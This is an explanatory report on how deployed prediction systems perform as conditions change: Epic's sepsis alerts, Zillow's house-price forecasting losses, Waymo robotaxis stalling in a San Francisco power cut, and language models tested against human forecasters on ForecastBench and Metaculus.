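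A score of 6 or more counted as an alert, and 6,971 stays had one. These included 843 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis, so the model caught 33% of cases (its sensitivity). Only 12% of alerts were right (its precision), compared with about 7% if stays had been flagged at random. Staff had failed to give antibiotics promptly in only 183 of the 843 cases, so the model could have sped up treatment in at most 7% of all sepsis cases.

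In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, gave two reasons for the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals and departments use in different ways. It had also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the government's and left out scores from after a clinician had acted. The model's age can't explain the gap, because the test began in the year the model was released.

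The first version also had antibiotics among its inputs, so it could score well partly by detecting that a doctor already suspected sepsis. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites a later evaluation in which the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, no better than guessing, when only predictions made before treatment counted. This resembles the leaks in backtests, because the model gained accuracy from information that came too late to be useful.

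### Alerts when COVID-19 arrived

A separate study, *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021), counted the model's alerts through a sudden change, the arrival of COVID-19. It covered November 2019 to April 2020 and lined up the hospitals by the date of their first COVID-19 case.

| Week, relative to the first COVID-19 case | Patients in the hospitals | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
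|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

The share rose partly because cancelled operations kept healthier patients away. Even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, the 953 earlier alerts spread over the remaining 6,634 patients would have raised the share only to 14%. The rest of the rise to 21% must come from additional alerts, and the total number of alerts did grow by 43%.

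The researchers didn't check which alerts were right, so these figures don't show that the model became less accurate. Many COVID-19 patients were dangerously ill, so an alert may have been justified even if the usual response, designed for bacterial sepsis, was not. The number of alerts was a problem for the nurses whether or not the alerts were justified. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient.

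A model trained in 2018 could not have used data on a disease that appeared in 2019. The change in alerts was easy to detect, however, because a hospital can count alerts every day without waiting to learn which patients had sepsis.

### The revised model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. Like XGBoost, it uses decision trees, and each hospital system can train it on its own past patients. It predicts sepsis under the Sepsis-3 definition, which requires both a suspected infection and failing organs. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

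*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed the updated model through 227,091 visits at four health systems, starting when each system switched to it. To compare the sites, the researchers set each site's alert threshold at the score that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Months followed | AUROC | Score needed for an alert | Flagged patients who developed sepsis | Sepsis cases left out |
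|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4 | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 17 | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 2 | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 13 | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

The original model kept running silently on the same patients and did worse than the new version at every site. Its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and 7–14% of the patients it flagged developed sepsis. Because both versions scored the same patients, a change in the patients can't explain the improvement.

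At Michigan, the new version caught 60% of sepsis cases, compared with 33% in the 2021 validation. Its positive predictive value was 13%, compared with 12% in 2021, even though sepsis was rarer among the patients tested. The two studies defined sepsis differently, so this comparison is only approximate.

The results are less favorable once the excluded cases in the table's last column are counted. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available yet, and left out patients who already met the definition of sepsis in that time. This removed 30% of the cases at Michigan. Alerts there came in time for 60% of the remaining cases, or about 42% of all cases (0.6 × 0.7).

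Precision also depends on what counts as a prediction. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* points out that many researchers judge such models per patient, for example by each patient's highest score, although nurses receive the alerts one at a time. Wong and colleagues judged every score separately in their 2026 study and found that staff would have had to check 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts, but precision remained low.

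None of this shows that the alerts save lives. Dutta and colleagues cite one study in which the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44% after a hospital introduced alerts from the first version. But they warn that staff watching for sepsis also record more mild cases, which lowers the death rate per case even if the alerts prevent no deaths.

### A model that held steady

Dutta and colleagues ran the second version silently at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the north-eastern United States, from 17 March to 31 August 2024. Staff never saw the scores, so the model couldn't influence treatment. The researchers had trained it on visits from January to May 2023 and changed nothing during the test, which covered 198,494 visits.

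Neither the weekly AUROC nor a weekly summary of precision showed detectable drift over the 24 weeks. The overall AUROC was 0.89, slightly above the 0.84–0.88 that Epic had measured at the three systems where it developed the model. The training data were by then 10 to 15 months old, so a frozen model can evidently keep performing well through a year of ordinary change in a hospital.

The test could have missed a small decline, because with roughly 240 sepsis cases a week, chance alone can move a weekly AUROC by almost 0.03 in either direction. The test also included no winter, when infections peak, and no change as abrupt as the arrival of COVID-19. The four-system study ran through a full year at two sites, but it gives only one figure per site for the whole period, so it can't show whether performance rose or fell during that time.

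Dutta and colleagues list age, diagnoses, laboratory results, vital signs and medication among the inputs, but not the date. A model often doesn't need the date here, because a patient's measurements already reflect much of the season's effect on her.

### Place, definition and mix of patients

Several causes other than drift can make a deployed model do badly, including a new location, though people often blame drift. According to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, the original sepsis model had an average AUROC of 0.65 over three studies, and 99.7% of the variation between the results reflected real differences instead of chance. In the 2026 comparison, when the same model was at least five years old, its AUROC ranged from 0.65 at its worst site to 0.84 at its best, which was as high as anything Epic had claimed. A hospital that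 installs a model and measures 0.65 can't conclude that the model has decayed, because it may never have worked well there.

A model's measured performance also depends on how the outcome is defined. Dutta and colleagues evaluated one set of scores against three official definitions of sepsis. The AUROC was 0.94 under the definition used for hospital quality reports, 0.89 under Sepsis-3, and 0.85 under the CDC's surveillance definition. If a hospital switched from the first definition to the third between two annual reviews, the model's AUROC would appear to fall by 0.09 even if neither the model nor the patients had changed.

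A change in the mix of patients can also lower a model's overall AUROC. For predictions of sepsis within eight hours, the AUROC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Patients in intensive care are all very ill, so it is harder to tell which will get worse. An epidemic that fills a hospital with very ill patients can therefore lower the overall figure even if the model does as well as before in each department.

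Michigan tested the model at a new site and under a new definition, so its fall from Epic's figures to 0.63 there is very weak evidence of change over time. To measure drift, a hospital has to compare a model's results with its earlier results at the same site, using the same definition and similar patients.

### How treatment hides a correct prediction

Comparing a model's alerts with recorded outcomes can understate its precision once staff act on the alerts. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would develop the condition without treatment, so its precision is 40%. Staff treat all 100 and prevent 20 of the 40 cases. The records now contain 100 alerts followed by 20 cases, so the measured precision is 20%.

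Suppose also that another 20 patients develop the condition without being flagged. The table compares the model's true performance with what the records show.

| Measure | If nobody had acted on the alerts | As recorded after treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who became ill (precision) | 40 of 100, or 40% | 20 of 100, or 20% |
| Cases that the model flagged (sensitivity) | 40 of 60, or 67% | 20 of 40, or 50% |
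| Unflagged patients who stayed well | 880 of 900, or 98% | 880 of 900, or 98% |

Effective treatment lowers a model's measured precision when it prevents the outcomes the model predicted. Suppose a model issues 100 alerts, and 40 of those patients would develop the condition without treatment. If treatment prevents 20 of those cases, measured precision is 20%, and if it prevents all 40, measured precision is zero. A different model whose predictions had deteriorated, with only 20 true cases among its 100 alerts and a treatment that did nothing, would also leave a record of 100 alerts and 20 cases. The alerts and outcomes alone are not enough to tell whether treatment worked or the predictions got worse.

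Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, showed that treating flagged patients can lower a model's measured performance. They altered the records behind a published hospital model as if some flagged patients had received a treatment that prevented some of the recorded bad outcomes. The model's measured AUROC fell substantially as treatment became more frequent and more effective, although its predictions stayed the same. In a second, fully simulated test, after the share of patients treated rose by 16 percentage points, measured sensitivity was about 40% too low and measured precision about 65% too low.

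Sepsis alerts can also cause the opposite error, making a model look more precise than it is. Under Sepsis-3, a doctor's orders for antibiotics and a culture (a test for microbes) define a suspected infection. Suppose alerts prompt doctors to place these orders for 10 more of the 100 flagged patients, whose organs are failing for some other reason. Those patients would count as sepsis cases, and if the alerts prevented no cases, the measured precision would rise from 40% to 50%. The 2026 four-system study may contain some of this error, as its researchers acknowledge. They found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the switch, which suggests the effect was small. The hospitals had also had alerts from the old version for years, so the new one disrupted their routines less than a first system would have.

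### Ways to recover the true figure

A hospital could hide the alerts for a random sample of flagged patients and see what happens to them. In the worked example, hiding 20 of the 100 alerts would be followed by about 8 cases, which gives the correct 40%. But with only 20 patients, the margin of error is about 21 percentage points either way. Treatment would also have prevented 4 of those 8 cases, so Ansari and colleagues consider this method ethically difficult once alerts have become part of normal care.

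Developers can also give the model the treatment as an input. This works only if treated and untreated patients are otherwise comparable, which they rarely are. Doctors treat the sickest patients, so the model usually learns to associate treatment with bad outcomes. It then predicts a higher risk for treated patients even though treatment has lowered their risk.

Ansari and colleagues instead correct the measured figure with an estimate of how many cases the treatment prevented:

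true precision = measured precision + (prevented cases as a share of all patients) / (share of patients flagged)

In the example, the alerts prevented 20 cases among 1,000 patients, or 0.02, and the model flagged 0.1 of the patients. The result is 0.20 + 0.02/0.1 = 0.40, as it should be. The hospital can't observe the prevented cases, so it has to estimate their number from how many more patients received the treatment after it deployed the model and how well the treatment works. If it estimated 30 instead of 20, it would calculate a precision of 50%.

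In the simulations, the corrected estimates were close to the true values, but the simulated patients met the method's assumptions. In a real hospital, an estimate of how well a treatment works can be wrong if doctors chose whom to treat for reasons that the records don't include. The method also handles only one prediction per patient, so it doesn't yet apply to a sepsis model that produces a new score every 15 minutes.

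### Detecting a change and choosing a response

The simplest monitoring compares incoming data with older data and doesn't require outcomes. *dashi* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2026) presents a free program that does this for health records. The program groups the records into batches, such as months, and measures how much the distribution of each input differs between each pair of batches. The measure, the Jensen–Shannon distance, is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. If 10% of patients have a high value on a blood test in one month and 30% in another, the distance is about 0.22.

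The program then plots each month as a point, with similar months close together. Points that return to the same area each year suggest a seasonal cycle, while a sudden jump suggests a change such as a new laboratory procedure. The program can also compare months separately for patients with and without the condition, which helps detect changes in the link between inputs and outcomes.

A large distance shows that the data have changed, but the model may still predict well. For this reason, dashi also trains a simple model on each batch and tests it on all the others, much as Holzinger and Colletti did with portraits and reviews. This shows whether old data still produce good predictions, but it requires outcomes, which treatment may have altered. It also tests dashi's own models, so a hospital still has to evaluate the model it uses.

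Some methods add up small deviations from the model's predictions as outcomes arrive, until the total passes a limit. According to Ansari and colleagues, one such method becomes less effective as clinicians' trust in the model grows. This is a problem because a trusted model is the most likely to change treatment.

After detecting a change, a hospital has to decide how to respond. Rahman and Tabassum proposed a policy for updating loan models only when needed. If the data have changed little, the operator does nothing. If the change is moderate, she adjusts the model's probabilities, but only when they no longer match the outcomes well enough. If the change is severe, she retrains the model. They assumed that retraining costs five times as much as an adjustment.

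Their rule hasn't been tested clinically, and the worked example shows how it could go wrong in a hospital. A measured precision of 20% instead of 40% would look like a failure and could trigger an update. The new model would learn from records that count the prevented cases as healthy patients, so it would estimate the risk of such patients at 20%. If the hospital sends alerts only above 30%, it would stop sending them for these patients, and the 20 cases would no longer be prevented.

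### How much hospitals actually monitor

Hospitals report fairly high rates of monitoring in surveys. TechTarget's *Hospital adoption of EHR integrated predictive AI spikes* reports that in 2024, 82% of American hospitals evaluated their predictive AI for accuracy, 74% evaluated it for bias, and 79% evaluated or monitored it after introducing it. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* describes a survey of over 2,400 hospitals a year earlier, in which 65% used AI or predictive models and only 61% of those had checked accuracy on their own data. The two surveys may have asked different questions, so the higher 2024 figures don't necessarily show progress.

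These percentages count hospitals, which can answer yes after checking one model once. Fewer hospitals evaluated all or most of their models. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, published in 2026, states that most clinical AI tools in use are never systematically re-evaluated. That claim and the hospital percentages can both be true if hospitals check a few prominent models and don't check the rest.

In a review cited by *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) came with a plan for monitoring after release. About 76% of the AI devices that the FDA had authorised by December 2025 were for radiology, according to Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026) in *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*. They recommend a method that warns radiologists in real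 time when confidence in a result is low, and suggest that policymakers consider requiring vendors to provide monitoring. Treatment interferes less with checking radiology models than with checking sepsis predictions. After a patient is treated for bleeding in the brain, an expert can still reread the original scan and check the model's answer, but no one can find out whether a treated patient would otherwise have developed sepsis.

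## Case reports: Zillow's house buying and driverless cars in a power cut

Forecast archives and hospital studies contain thousands of predictions, enough to estimate how often a system is right. Public debate more often focuses on single episodes. In 2021 the American property company Zillow closed a business that bought houses at prices based on its own forecasts, after losing hundreds of millions of dollars on it. In December 2025 driverless taxis run by Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, stopped at San Francisco junctions when a power cut switched off the traffic lights. Both companies published accounts of these events. They had the best data, but also an interest in how investors and regulators saw what had happened.

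### How Zillow Offers was meant to make money

Zillow's website is known for the Zestimate, an automatic estimate of what a home is worth. In 2018 the company began buying homes through a service called Zillow Offers. An owner could ask for an offer and sell quickly, and Zillow would then renovate and resell the house. In a letter to shareholders quoted by WRAL TechWire, Zillow said it aimed to be a "market maker, not a market risk taker". A market maker earns a little on each of many trades and tries not to bet on the direction of prices. To do this with houses, Zillow had to forecast prices three to six months ahead. Its target was an average profit or loss of no more than 2%.

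Zillow's annual report for 2021 (*Form 10-K*) gives the Zestimate's median error as 2.65% for homes listed for sale and 7.26% for homes not on the market. These are errors in estimating a home's current value, so they don't include any change in the market before Zillow could resell the home.

A small forecast error can wipe out such a thin margin. Suppose Zillow expects to sell a house for $400,000, and that buying, renovating and selling it will cost $392,000. The planned profit is $8,000, or 2%, and a sale price 2% below the forecast removes all of it. Now suppose prices rise by 0.5% a month instead of the 1.5% Zillow expected. If it planned to sell after three months, the price is 2.9% below the forecast and Zillow loses about $3,700. If it planned to sell after six, the price is 5.8% below and the loss is about $15,000. A house buyer can therefore lose money even while prices are rising.

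Errors about individual houses partly cancel out across thousands of purchases, but an error about the whole market affects every house in the same direction. Individual errors also cancel less fully because owners are more likely to accept offers that are too high. Zillow's estimates could therefore be right on average for all the houses it valued and still be too high for those it bought. Suppose half of all offers are 5% too high and half are 5% too low, and owners accept 15% of the high offers but only 5% of the low ones. Zillow then buys from 10% of the owners, which is about the share it reported, and overpays by 2.5% on average.

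### The market of 2021

On a call with investors in November 2021, Zillow (2021) explained how its forecasts had gone wrong. In the first half of the year, house prices rose faster than its forecasting process could keep up with. After a strong first quarter, managers decided to buy houses faster. Prices rose much more slowly in the second half, and Zillow found that it had paid more for many houses than it now expected to sell them for.

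In the second quarter, Zillow made an average of 5.76% on the houses it sold. In the fourth quarter, according to Zillow's *4Q21 Shareholder Letter* (2022), it lost an average of $24,738 per house, or 6.19% of the sale price, before interest. Both were far outside the 2% target, by similar amounts.

Zillow was also buying houses much faster than it could learn whether its forecasts were right. Michigan Public (2021) reports that Zillow bought 9,680 houses in the third quarter and sold 3,032, so it bought about three houses for each sale that tested an earlier forecast. This is the problem of label delay, although other people's sales gave Zillow earlier signs of a slowdown.

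On 2 November Zillow announced that it would close the business and published its results for that quarter, which included a $304 million reduction in the recorded value of its houses. Inman's *Zillow sees revenue tick up as tension mounts over iBuyer fallout* (2021) quotes Rich Barton, the chief executive, as saying that the error rate had been "far more volatile than we thought possible". He told investors that Zillow could have blamed exceptional events and adjusted its models, but it would be naive to expect no more such events.

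Zillow's next forecast was wrong in the opposite direction. In November it expected another $240–265 million of write-downs in the fourth quarter, but they came to $93 million because houses sold for more than it had expected. It also sold 8,353 houses instead of the planned 5,000 or so. A company that is closing a business may prefer a cautious forecast, so this error is weaker evidence about its models than the earlier errors are.

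### Was the price model to blame?

Two weeks before the closure, Zillow had explained its troubles differently. National Mortgage Professional's *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff* (2021) reports that the company stopped signing new purchase contracts in October because of a renovation backlog and limited capacity. In its announcement of the closure, Zillow (2021) also gave renovation and resale capacity as the main reason third-quarter revenue was below target.

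The backlog explains the low revenue better than it explains the write-down. A delay adds holding costs, such as taxes, utilities and maintenance, which came to about $4,000 per house sold in 2021, or half the $8,000 profit in the example. It also leaves the company exposed to the market for longer. But while prices are still rising, a delay alone doesn't make a house worth less than it cost. Zillow took the write-down because it had paid prices that were too high for the market that followed.

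The decision to buy faster made that error much more expensive. Zillow's *Reported Consolidated Results* shows that the value of the homes it held rose from $491 million to $3,758 million in nine months. The write-down was about 7.5% of the cost of the homes it held in September. The same percentage error on the January stock would have cost about $37 million, which the company could have absorbed easily. The model may have caused the error, but managers chose how much money to risk on it. The loss figures don't show how much of the overpayment came from the model and how much came from pressure to buy more houses.

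Zillow Offers was also losing money before the forecasts failed so badly. In 2020, the part of the company that included it lost $320 million before tax, or about $60,000 for each of the 5,337 houses sold. In 2021 it lost $881 million, of which $408 million was write-downs. Without the write-downs, the loss would have been about $31,000 per house. Growth was reducing the cost per house, as Zillow had planned, but the business was still far from profitable. Barton told investors that the company could probably solve its forecasting and operating problems in most markets, but that growing to the necessary size would put too much capital at risk.

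Zillow's rivals Opendoor and Offerpad also used pricing models to make quick offers, and they went on buying houses after Zillow stopped. This suggests that a company using similar methods could survive the slowdown of 2021. In 2022, however, mortgage rates rose sharply, Opendoor took large write-downs of its own, and Redfin, another property company, closed its house-buying business. Zillow, Opendoor and Offerpad bought different houses in different places, so we can't tell from their results whose pricing model was best. Together, these events do suggest that Zillow managed the risks of the business badly in 2021 and that its rivals faced those risks too.

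### Driverless cars at dark traffic lights

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Over 130,000 customers lost power, and Waymo had more than 800 cars in the Bay Area (Jacobs, *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*). Videos showed several Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing (Mijares Torres, 2025, *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*).

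Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. A car sometimes also sends a request for a human employee to confirm that its plan is safe. Waymo introduced these checks when it had fewer cars, and says that they worked in smaller power cuts. On that Saturday its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

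An example with invented figures shows how this can happen. Suppose a fleet reaches 25 dark signals a minute and asks for help at one in five, making five requests a minute. If the staff can answer four a minute, the queue grows by one car every minute. After an hour, 60 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask will wait 15 minutes. This ignores that a waiting car makes no further requests. In a power cut a tenth of the size, there is one request every two minutes and almost no wait. Neither a test with one car nor a small real power cut would reveal the problem.

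A post from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some of the stopped robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff may have had to free particular cars first. That is difficult if the remote assistance system treats every car as a separate problem. Asking for help is a cautious choice for a single car at a quiet junction, but when hundreds of cars may need help in the same hour, it can block streets that ambulances and fire engines need.

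Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reports that Waymo said at 4 p.m. that it was still operating. At 5:46 p.m. Mayor Daniel Lurie texted the company's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, about a car blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. Waymo paused the service at 6 p.m., but the messages suggest that the mayor didn't learn this until after 8. Service resumed the next day.

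### Changes since the power cut

Waymo promised to send its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively, and to improve its emergency plans and its training for first responders. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, said that the cars could have avoided the jams if Waymo had let them proceed without human confirmation. By contrast, Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, calls for federal rules on remote operations, including backup staff for catastrophic failures (Cyprus Mail, *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*, 2026).

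Either remedy would work in the example. If the cars asked for help at one dark signal in ten, they would make 2.5 requests a minute and the staff could keep up. Doubling the staff would also prevent the queue. But with fewer checks, a car's mistake is more likely to go unnoticed, and extra staff would have little to do on most days. Waymo's promised update is closer to what Riggs recommends.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and its Public Utilities Commission, which license robotaxis, said they were looking into the incident. The DMV was also drafting rules for remote drivers. In July 2026, after Waymo cars were involved in gridlock on the Fourth of July, Lurie asked the state for standards covering major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). DiFeliciantonio reports in *San Francisco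 is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (2026) that the city then took its concerns to the federal government.

In November 2026 the DMV ordered Waymo off California's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard". KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports that Waymo linked the order to encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. The next day Waymo suspended its service across the Bay Area during a storm, according to Focal News' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (2026). Holiday crowds, roadworks and floods are different problems from dark traffic signals, so these events don't show whether the changes made after the power cut work.

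### One bad evening and 100 million miles

In its account of the power cut, Waymo also cited more than 100 million miles of driverless travel and a record of improving road safety. The company publishes comparisons in which its cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. A car stopped at a junction with its hazard lights on usually doesn't count as a crash, so a low crash rate is consistent with a few hours of blocked junctions and doesn't show that the cars will keep out of the way in an emergency.

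Miles driven are also the wrong measure of experience here. A hundred million miles include a huge number of ordinary junctions, but probably very few power cuts that affected a third of a city. The cars in a power cut all face the same conditions, so 800 cars in one power cut are much closer to one test than to 800 separate tests. Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that regulators should now require proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. A good record on ordinary days can't prove that they can, but simulating the whole fleet could provide some evidence.

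### What the companies could have foreseen

House prices change over months and years, and in 2021 even their direction was hard to predict a year ahead. In November, Fortune (2021) compared forecasts for the end of 2022. Goldman Sachs expected prices to rise by 16%, while the Mortgage Bankers Association expected them to fall by 2.5%. Zillow needed forecasts only three to six months ahead, which is easier, and it could see the latest sales. Some of its error was probably avoidable, but the disagreement among experts suggests that a careful buyer would still have been off by several percent in some quarters.

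Nobody could have known the date of the substation fire, but Waymo knew that power cuts happen and had written a rule for them. Once the lights had gone out, it could have estimated the number of requests for help from the number of cars, the number of dark signals and how often cars had sent requests in earlier power cuts. It could also have worked out in advance how many staff it would need if such a fire occurred.

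Zillow could have made a similar calculation without forecasting the market any better. A 7.5% error on $4 billion worth of houses costs $300 million, whenever it happens. In both cases, testing one house or one car would have missed the main danger, because the damage came from many errors or requests at the same time. The cases support the 2022 group's point about change on several scales. They give less support to the idea that a better learning method was needed, since buying fewer houses or hiring more staff would also have reduced the harm.

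### Why cases don't give failure rates

A single case can show that a kind of failure is possible and how it happens, but not how common it is, because journalists and regulators have little reason to report a system that works. Suppose a thousand organisations use AI in changing conditions and newspapers cover ten failures. Those ten stories could appear whether 20 of the systems had failed or 400, and an eleventh story wouldn't help a reader tell which.

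Selection also affects which events within each case get attention. Videos from San Francisco showed the stranded cars but not the thousands of successful crossings. Waymo's figure of 7,000 partly corrects this impression, but the company didn't say how many cars waited too long, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from its account. Zillow's large profit in the second quarter of 2021 was nearly as far from the target as its later loss, but the business became famous as a forecasting failure because of the loss.

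Companies that sell forecasts have an incentive to publish their successes. The data company YipitData advertises that in early September 2021 it projected that Zillow Offers would miss its revenue target by a wide margin. If it did make that projection, outsiders could see part of the problem two months before the closure. But YipitData chose this example after it knew the result, so readers would need to see its other projections from that year to judge whether it was skilled or lucky.

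## Live tests of language models on events still to come

A forecaster who commits to a prediction before the outcome can't report only her successes afterwards. Testing large language models on future events also prevents the leaks that spoil backtests, because nobody can train a model on an event that hasn't happened yet. Questions about the future are therefore the cleanest test of whether a general-purpose AI can follow a changing world.

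So far, though, live tests have provided little evidence about how well language models forecast change over years. ForecastBench, a benchmark described below, asks about dates from a week to ten years ahead. But when *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) scored data-series questions from autumn 2025 in April 2026, only the forecasts for 7, 30 and 90 days ahead had answers.

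The forecasts also don't lead to any action, such as treating a patient or buying a house. An organisation usually wants a conditional forecast, which predicts what would happen if it acted. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when researchers tested conditional questions about a year earlier, the AI systems of the time did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. The experts consulted for the post thought AI was still behind the best human forecasters on conditional questions.

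### Scoring a probability

Many of these tests use the Brier score, the squared error of a stated probability, as the weather studies did. Suppose a forecaster gives three events probabilities of 70%, 20% and 90%. The first happens and the other two don't. Her scores are (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09, (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, which average 0.31. Somebody who answered 50% every time would have scored 0.25, so she did worse, even though her forecasts were on the correct side of 50% for two of the three events. If she had said 60% instead of 90% for the last one, her average would have been 0.16.

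ForecastBench converts the average into a Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √average), so that higher is better and always answering 50% scores 50. The forecaster in the example gets 44, or 60 with the more cautious last answer.

Even a perfect forecaster can't reach 100 on uncertain events. If she gives 70% to events that happen 70% of the time, her average squared error is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, an index of 54. A score therefore means little unless we know how hard the questions were. When Murphy compared 12 versions of forecasting systems on 400 questions, differences between the questions explained 62% of the variation in scores, and differences between the systems explained 2.7%.

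### Parity on ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which releases 500 questions every two weeks. Half are market questions, taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites, many of which concern one-off events. A program generates the other half, the dataset questions, from series such as temperatures, share prices and economic statistics. They typically ask whether a value will be higher on a future date than it is now. The human comparison group consists of superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments.

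In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* still ranked the superforecasters ahead of every model. AI systems matched them on dataset questions in May 2026, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, and by July several were statistically indistinguishable from them overall. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. It was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

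Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has a financial interest in the comparison, but the Institute lists the same weakness among its own caveats and plans a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) adds that 39 superforecasters answered once, and that only 57 of their market questions have been resolved. The AI systems have answered entirely different questions, so the benchmark has to adjust the scores for difficulty.

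That adjustment also distorts the trend. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) put the superforecasters at 80.3 on market questions in April and the nearest AI at 75.8. By August the superforecasters had 75.6 and Cassi had 76.6. The superforecasters' score fell even though they hadn't changed any forecasts, because the benchmark rescales every score by the average difficulty of all its questions, and the newer questions were harder.

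Forecasters can also see the market price of each question, or the equivalent figure from a forecasting site. Dominus, who writes under a pseudonym but used public data, calculated that someone who repeated this price would have scored about 70.9 in August. Of 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did demonstrably better once he allowed for the number of comparisons. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest.

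His test is somewhat harsher than it sounds, because it uses the price on the day the forecasts were due, ten days newer than the one in the question. But even against the older price, 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries scored no better than a copy would have. The benchmark's own baseline models scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, hardly better than answering 50% to everything. Those models are weaker than Cassi's system and lack its tools, but parity on these questions still means that the best AI and the best people both add at most a little to what a crowd of other forecasters already knew.

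### Tournaments on Metaculus

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, makes copying harder by hiding the forecasts of its human professionals (Pros) from the AI systems (bots) it tests. From January to April 2026, 173 bots answered 297 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten Pros answered 99 of the same questions. Metaculus chose the best bots by their results on the other questions, then compared their combined forecast with that of the Pros. A score of zero means equal accuracy, and a negative score means the bots did worse. The table combines the latest Metaculus result with the earlier ones listed in *AI forecasting in 2026*.

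| Season | Bots' score against the Pros | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |

The bots made no visible progress for a year and then closed nearly the whole gap with the Pros by the next comparison. With about a hundred questions per season, part of that jump could be chance, but some of it is almost certainly real because the last two intervals don't overlap. In February, Metaculus (2026) had projected that AI would pass the Pros by mid-2027. That projection was for single models with a standard prompt, which is a harder test for AI than using a team of the best bots.

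Individual Pros kept a clearer lead, with nine of the ten beating every bot on the shared questions. As a team, the Pros did better than the bots on 64% of the questions, but the bots' wins were often by larger margins. The bots were slightly ahead on the 21 numerical questions and slightly behind on the yes-or-no and multiple-choice ones, though Metaculus warns against drawing strong conclusions from such small groups of questions.

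The seasonal Metaculus Cup is open to people and bots. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on 5 September 2026 an AI won it for the first time. Other AIs took second and fifth place among hundreds of entrants. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would reach at least five people who hadn't been passengers on a particular ship.

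Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot, by his estimate, in less than 150 hours, with a couple of thousand dollars of computing power and data. He beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. The startups' elaborate methods may add little, or he may have been lucky. His bot was also leading a separate competition for AIs at the time, which suggests that luck wasn't the whole explanation.

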